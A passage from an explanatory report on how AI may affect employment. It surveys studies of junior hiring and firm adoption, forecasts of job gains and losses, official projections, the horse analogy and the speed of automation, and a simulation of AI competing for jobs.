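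Higher interest rates explain little of the gap in this sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that remote work makes little difference, while Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) also cites studies that found no distinct decline in junior hiring after language models arrived. The shortfall among young workers in these payroll records is large, but its cause and its size nationwide remain uncertain.

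### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms can help researchers isolate the effect of AI, because two firms may employ people in the same occupation but adopt AI at different times. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) made this comparison in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred that a company had adopted AI when its job postings mentioned work with generative AI. They then compared the company's foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies, because a parent's decision to adopt AI is less likely to reflect conditions in the affiliate's own market.

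Affiliates of AI adopters came to employ a smaller share of junior workers, mainly because they added senior ones. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose 6.7 percent, junior employment fell 3 percent, and the junior share fell 1.9 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with juniors making up about three tenths of the workforce, which would mean total employment rose by roughly 4 percent. Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe the evidence for overall growth as only suggestive.

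Even if firms that adopted AI grew, they may have taken customers from rivals, so demand for their products could still be inelastic. To show that AI adds jobs by making a product cheaper, a study would have to include those rivals.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, find a similar offset inside firms. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks were more exposed to AI on average, but it fell less where exposure was limited to a few tasks and workers could shift to the rest. AI also made firms more productive, and as they grew they needed more people in all occupations. The net effect on employment was small. The data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI that predates chatbots.

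More recent studies of hiring are less encouraging. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical hiring without lengthening the time it took to fill vacancies, so adopters probably wanted fewer new people rather than just struggling to find them. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures the exposure of public companies across the American economy by how closely their share prices follow weekly use of AI agents. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine months. The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear effect once the study accounted for agents.

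Share prices are an indirect measure, and job postings can fall without employment falling. Still, the difference between agents and other AI is a reason not to infer too much from stable employment before agents became common.

Firms can also change what a job involves without changing how many people do it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms changed both the mix of jobs they advertised and the tasks within those jobs. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix explained about 71 percent of the shift in senior postings. For junior postings, rewritten tasks also mattered. A study that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss these changes in tasks.

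### Job losses in white-collar industries

The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, describes job losses since late 2022 in white-collar industries that had grown steadily in the 2010s: finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. It attributes the losses to companies correcting their overhiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations and automating more work, partly with AI. AI is only one possible cause, and its share of the losses is unknown.

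These industries produce over 40 percent of American GDP, and their output has kept growing while they lost jobs. Output per worker has therefore risen faster than output, as it did in steel after 1960. Strongly elastic demand may have reduced the job losses, but so far it has not prevented them.

### Why stable employment fits several explanations

Employment in many exposed occupations has changed less than in these industries, which some people take as evidence that demand is elastic. Under the formula a × (f × s × ε − 1) + d, employment can also stay the same for other reasons. The three occupations in this made-up example have stable employment today but would respond very differently if AI began to raise productivity by 9 percent a year.

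| Explanation | Productivity growth today (a) | Price response (f × s × ε) | Other demand growth (d) | Job growth today | Job growth if a rises to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic enough demand | 3% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow adoption | 0% | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | −6.3% |
| Offsetting demand shift | 3% | 0.3 | 2.1% | 0% | −4.2% |

Shifts among workers can also cancel out. If firms employ fewer juniors and more seniors, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink found, total employment in the occupation may hardly change. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms are replacing some labor with AI at 4% to 5% of the cost, but cautions that total demand for labor could still rise, for instance if firms need enough new workers to run the AI.

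Slow adoption is probably part of the explanation. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. Workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would have fallen by only about 2 percent on average, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects jobs.

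Meng and Chen calculate whether studies that found no clear effect on employment could have detected such cuts. In the surveys, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of working time spent using AI. Meng and Chen reanalyze a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale and find that the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.39 percent, so all the saved time could have gone into job cuts. In another comparison, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.45 percent, and turning all the saved time into job cuts would cause a loss of 0.35 percent.

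In the employment formula, full conversion occurs when buyers don't respond to price at all. The Budget Lab comparison is also consistent with employment gains of up to 0.58 percent for each percent of working time spent with AI. If the reported savings equal the productivity gain and other demand grew equally fast in exposed and unexposed occupations, f × s × ε could be anything from zero to about 2.6. If wages were the only cost and buyers received the whole saving, that range would include Bessen's elasticities for both cotton in 1810 and steel in 1982. We therefore can't tell from stable employment so far whether AI-exposed occupations resemble an industry early in its growth or one long past its peak.

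The calculation is uncertain. Meng and Chen assume that employment responds equally to AI use in every occupation and that hours of use rise in proportion to exposure. They also made several choices after seeing the results. Because 0.39 is so close to 0.36, slightly more precise data could rule out full conversion. That would exclude only a price response of zero, so demand could still be inelastic.

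They want employment trackers to publish hours of AI use by occupation. Those figures would show where employment is stable only because few people use AI. To tell whether demand grew because it is elastic or for other reasons, researchers would still need the price data that Imas wants.

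## Using the historical curves in forecasts of AI and jobs

Employment data so far are consistent with either a future boom or a future decline in AI-exposed work, so forecasters need other grounds for their predictions. Those who expect growth mostly rely on history, while those who expect large losses argue that AI differs too much from earlier machines for the history to apply.

### Forecasts of growth and of large losses

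Apollo economist Torsten Slok expects cheaper professional work to create jobs in law, accounting and consulting, according to *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026). He calls this the "Jevons employment effect", after the Jevons paradox, and expects clients to buy more legal work once AI makes lawyers more efficient. His prediction requires that many clients want legal work they can't afford today and that the extra work still takes some of a lawyer's time. In Jevons's example, every additional steam engine burned coal, but AI can draft some contracts without a lawyer. Angelo questions whether enough unmet demand exists and notes that accounting software eliminated bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew.

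*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the investment firm a16z, makes the broader claim that cheap inputs lead to new products, as cheap fossil fuels led to plastics. These products create jobs only if people make them.

Schickling, Vanguard's chief economist, bases his forecast on the history of bank tellers. He thinks AI is still in an "ATM phase", in which it automates tasks without changing how work is organized, and he considers large white-collar job losses unlikely. In his view, such losses would require a change like mobile banking, which removed the need to visit a branch. His forecast assumes that automating tasks leaves most jobs intact and that a change of that kind isn't close. The teller evidence supports both assumptions only weakly, since ATMs probably added few jobs and official forecasters still expected teller employment to grow after it had peaked.

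Edwards (2026), in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong expect AI to raise labor productivity by 15 percent. From the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses, they infer that 6 to 7 percent of workers will lose their jobs during adoption and that unemployment will rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak.

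The small rise in unemployment depends on slow adoption. If 6.5 percent of workers lose their jobs evenly over ten years and take about eleven months on average to find new work, unemployment rises by 0.6 percentage points. If the same losses happen within two years, it rises by about 3 points, even if finding work takes no longer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast of large losses. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that he described AI as a general substitute for labor in a January 2026 essay. If he is right, displaced workers can no longer simply move to tasks that machines don't do. His forecast also depends on employers adopting AI within a few years.

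By May 2026 Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox himself. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. But they will all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. Amodei also warned that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies and could cause great disruption.

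Fortune reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material AI-driven rise in unemployment by July 2026. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so this doesn't refute it, but most forecasters expect less disruption than he does. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist, AI company employee and member of the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labor force participation, in line with demographic change.

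### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total US employment will grow by 5.9 million jobs, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is 3.5 percent growth, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. Health care and social assistance is projected to add over 2.2 million jobs, and computer and mathematical occupations are projected to grow by 7.3 percent. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, partly because of AI.

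The Bureau assumes full employment in 2035 and derives the number of jobs largely from the number of people who will want to work, so its projected total is not evidence that AI won't cause mass unemployment. It also assumes that productivity grows as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's method would project higher output and the same employment, which amounts to assuming that total demand grows exactly as fast as productivity.

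The Bureau of Labor Statistics' method could show jobs shifting between industries if AI raised productivity more in some than in others, but the Bureau has no data on those differences and leaves them out. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has historically.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for particular occupations when it finds convincing evidence. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the changes affect computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and law. Alongside the projections, the Bureau published new categories of AI exposure and placed 206 occupations in the highest one. TechInformed explains that these categories compare how much AI can do in different occupations and do not predict which jobs will disappear.

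### Horses and full automation

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that technology might replace workers as it had replaced horses. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that horses also once seemed safe from technology. Railroads replaced the stagecoach, yet the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Cars and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 only three million remained.

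These figures fit a later and higher peak better. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) puts the number at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, a sixfold rise that was followed by a fall of 89 percent.

The use of horses also followed an inverted U. It grew while railroads carried goods and passengers between cities, because horses still moved them within cities. It then declined because the combustion engine could do nearly all of the horse's work, not because demand was satiated. People wanted more transportation than ever, but meeting that demand no longer required horses.

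Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad compared with machines. That advantage ensures that some useful work remains, but not that it pays enough to live on. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) takes up the objection that horses must have had a comparative advantage too. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* explains that horses were replaced anyway because an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care.

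In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave several reasons why people differ from horses. People want other people to provide some services, such as coaching and therapy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected that machines would be unable to do many things people can do for at least another decade. That decade has passed, and AI can now do much more mental work. People can also own capital and vote, but these advantages protect incomes more directly than jobs. For employment, the desire for human contact is their most durable reason.

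Economic Forces uses similar reasoning to show that demand for labor is unlikely to fall to zero. If AI left no human labor in 85 percent of the economy and workers received 30 percent of spending in the rest, they would receive 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). The arithmetic is right, but if workers receive about 60 percent today, total spending would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total pay the same.

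Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. This is good evidence that machines rarely took over a whole occupation in those sixty years. But the count misses occupations that nearly disappeared. More than nine tenths of telephone operator jobs had gone, yet the occupation still counted as surviving. By the same measure, horses would have counted as surviving in 1960, though few were still used for work. The machines of that period also did a much narrower range of work than today's AI.

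### How speed changes the curve

Employment peaks sooner when productivity grows faster. In the earlier numerical example, where price starts at 4 and the elasticity of demand equals the price, employment peaks when productivity has quadrupled. The table shows how long that takes at three rates of productivity growth, and the last column shows how fast jobs disappear while productivity quadruples again.

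| Productivity growth per year | Years to the peak | Extra years if population grows 1% a year | Jobs lost per year after the peak, without population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47 | 14 | 1.3% |
| 6% | 24 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 25% | 6 | 0.2 | 10% |

If careers last forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Retirements can therefore cover most of a 3 percent annual decline in jobs, roughly the pace in cotton and steel. If employment fell 25 percent a year, jobs would disappear ten times as fast as people retire.

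Population growth also does less to sustain employment when automation is fast. In cotton, it kept employment rising for about sixty years after demand had become inelastic. But population adds much less to demand in six years than in forty-seven, so when productivity grows by 25 percent a year, it delays the peak in employment by only two or three months. The long gap in the historical cases between demand becoming inelastic and employment falling is therefore a poor guide to how much warning there would be if automation were fast.

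Buyers may also respond too slowly to prevent job losses. Lichtenberg points out that new demand takes time to emerge and employers need time to expand. If productivity rises 25 percent in a year and sales haven't yet changed, an industry needs 20 percent fewer workers, even if demand is elastic in the long run.

The example also supports Bessen's point that faster progress creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, since employment grows fivefold before the peak whether that takes 47 years or six. But a worker who spends four years of a six-year boom in training has little time left to benefit from it.

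AI models can improve quickly while output per worker, on which employment depends, grows slowly, because firms take time to adopt new technology. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but saw measurable gains only in the late 1990s. It cites a Census Bureau survey that found about 20 percent of American firms use AI. In another survey, 80 percent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Bessen recently estimated that output per worker is growing by only 6 percent a year even among software developers.

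### Many occupations at once

In the past, displaced workers could usually look for work the same machine didn't affect. Farm families moved to factories, and young women who might have become telephone operators became typists or waitresses. AI could affect typing, accounting and customer service at the same time.

The more occupations lose jobs, the more the others have to grow to absorb the displaced workers. If an occupation with 2 percent of all jobs disappears, the others have to grow by about 2 percent. OpenAI classifies 54 percent of American jobs as highly exposed to AI. If those occupations lost a tenth of their jobs, the other occupations would have to grow by about 12 percent.

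Economic Forces answers that when products get cheaper, people spend the savings on other things. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to goods, but about two thirds now goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of each dollar. Research cited in the piece attributes over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes, which suggests that people will keep buying services from other people as they get richer. Economic Forces also presents a counterargument from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep creating new products that compete for the same spending.

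Past shifts in spending suggest that new jobs will probably appear, but displaced workers may not be able to take them. For example, nurse practitioner is the fastest-growing occupation in the official projections, with growth of 41 percent by 2035, but an office clerk would need years of training to become one.

New occupations could also absorb workers. Edwards cites Briggs and Dong as saying that only 40 percent of American workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. The share in newer occupations therefore grew by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. At that pace, occupations created over the next five years would employ about 3.5 percent of workers by the end of that period. That would help with gradual job losses but wouldn't be enough if half of entry-level office jobs disappeared in the same five years.

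### AI workers competing for new jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) includes all three objections in some form. It simulates 300 human workers and 25 firms, with AI systems applying for jobs alongside the people. Each firm adds positions when it expects them to pay for themselves, and hires the cheapest applicant who can do the work. AI costs 70 percent of a human wage and applies to several firms at once, while people take time to find openings.

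| Elasticity of demand facing each firm | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Share of jobs AI holds | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 35% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 32% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 32% | 0.3 |

Every elasticity in the table is above 1, the threshold above which Bessen's formula predicts job growth, yet unemployment rises in the simulation. The formula assumes that people do all the labor each unit of output still requires. In the simulation, AI fills about a third of the jobs, including new ones, and firms have to pay for the AI.

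The threshold is higher because AI's share of jobs exceeds the percentage by which it lowers labor cost. As a rough example, if AI takes a third of the jobs and does them for 30 percent less than human workers, average labor cost falls by only 10 percent. But total jobs must grow by half for the number of human jobs to stay the same. If firms pass the saving on to customers, the elasticity of demand must be about 3.8 for demand to grow that much. If AI cost nothing, labor cost would fall by a third and the threshold would return to 1.

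The calculation leaves out vacancies, which matter in the simulation. At an elasticity of 4, firms add only 33 percent more positions, but AI also fills some positions that would otherwise have stayed empty. Even so, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can take a job without lowering prices enough to create another. Fofanah finds the largest rise in unemployment, 9.2 points, when AI costs as much as a person and firms dismiss no one, so that AI takes openings without giving firms a reason to expand.

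The elasticities also describe demand for each firm's own product, so an elasticity of 4 may be realistic for one firm but far too high for its industry. The small effects at 4 and 8 therefore give little reason to expect small effects across an industry. On the other hand, the model keeps wages fixed, so people can't compete by accepting lower pay. Fofanah calls the parameters stylized and says the results don't estimate effects in real markets.

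### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions of mass unemployment have so far been wrong. In 1964 a group of scientists and social theorists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computerized production would need less and less human labor, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount. Goldman Sachs cites this record as a reason for optimism, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. But the record can't show that the next technology will resemble the earlier ones, since forecasts that machines would replace horses also had a poor record in 1900, before machines largely replaced them.

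Researchers can test forecasts about particular occupations more directly. In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and classified about 47 percent of American jobs as high-risk. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, July 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, compared these estimates with what happened to 70 of the occupations between 2019 and 2024.

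| Estimated risk | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% |

The forecast was partly right, since low-risk occupations did better on average, but it predicted individual occupations poorly. Half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs, and employment changes in the high-risk group ranged from a 51 percent fall for telemarketers to a 131 percent rise for fashion and other models.

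The averages give every occupation equal weight, so small ones can distort them. Leaving out one small occupation, models, makes the high-risk group's average −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's. The 70 occupations are also unrepresentative, because Broady and colleagues took them from lists of the occupations where AI is most and least useful. The pandemic disrupted employment during the period for reasons unrelated to automation.

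The study also compared occupations by how well Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could do their work. Employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1 percent in those where it was least useful. This is further evidence that exposure to AI alone doesn't predict job losses, although the data end in 2024, before AI agents became common.

None of this shows that forecasts using demand elasticity would have done better. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how buyers would respond to lower prices, and Broady and colleagues didn't test demand either. Optimistic forecasts can also be wrong, as the official projection for bank tellers was.

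### Bessen's limit of ten to twenty years

When Bessen applied his model to AI in 2018, he limited the analysis to the next ten or twenty years, a period that ends between 2028 and 2038. He did so because markets where demand is elastic today might become saturated as AI cuts costs, and because AI might eventually replace people completely in many more occupations.

He expected the elasticity of demand to change slowly if AI served the same industries as earlier computers. He gave the encouraging example of paralegals, whose numbers had grown while software took over much of the searching through legal documents. He also thought AI might create entirely new products, which would make employment harder to predict but could add unforeseen jobs.

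Both reasons for the limit depend on how far AI advances, not on how many years pass. Productivity rises by about 80 percent in twenty years if it grows 3 percent a year, but in less than three years if it grows 25 percent a year. In some occupations, such as translation and customer service, AI may also replace workers completely before demand is saturated.
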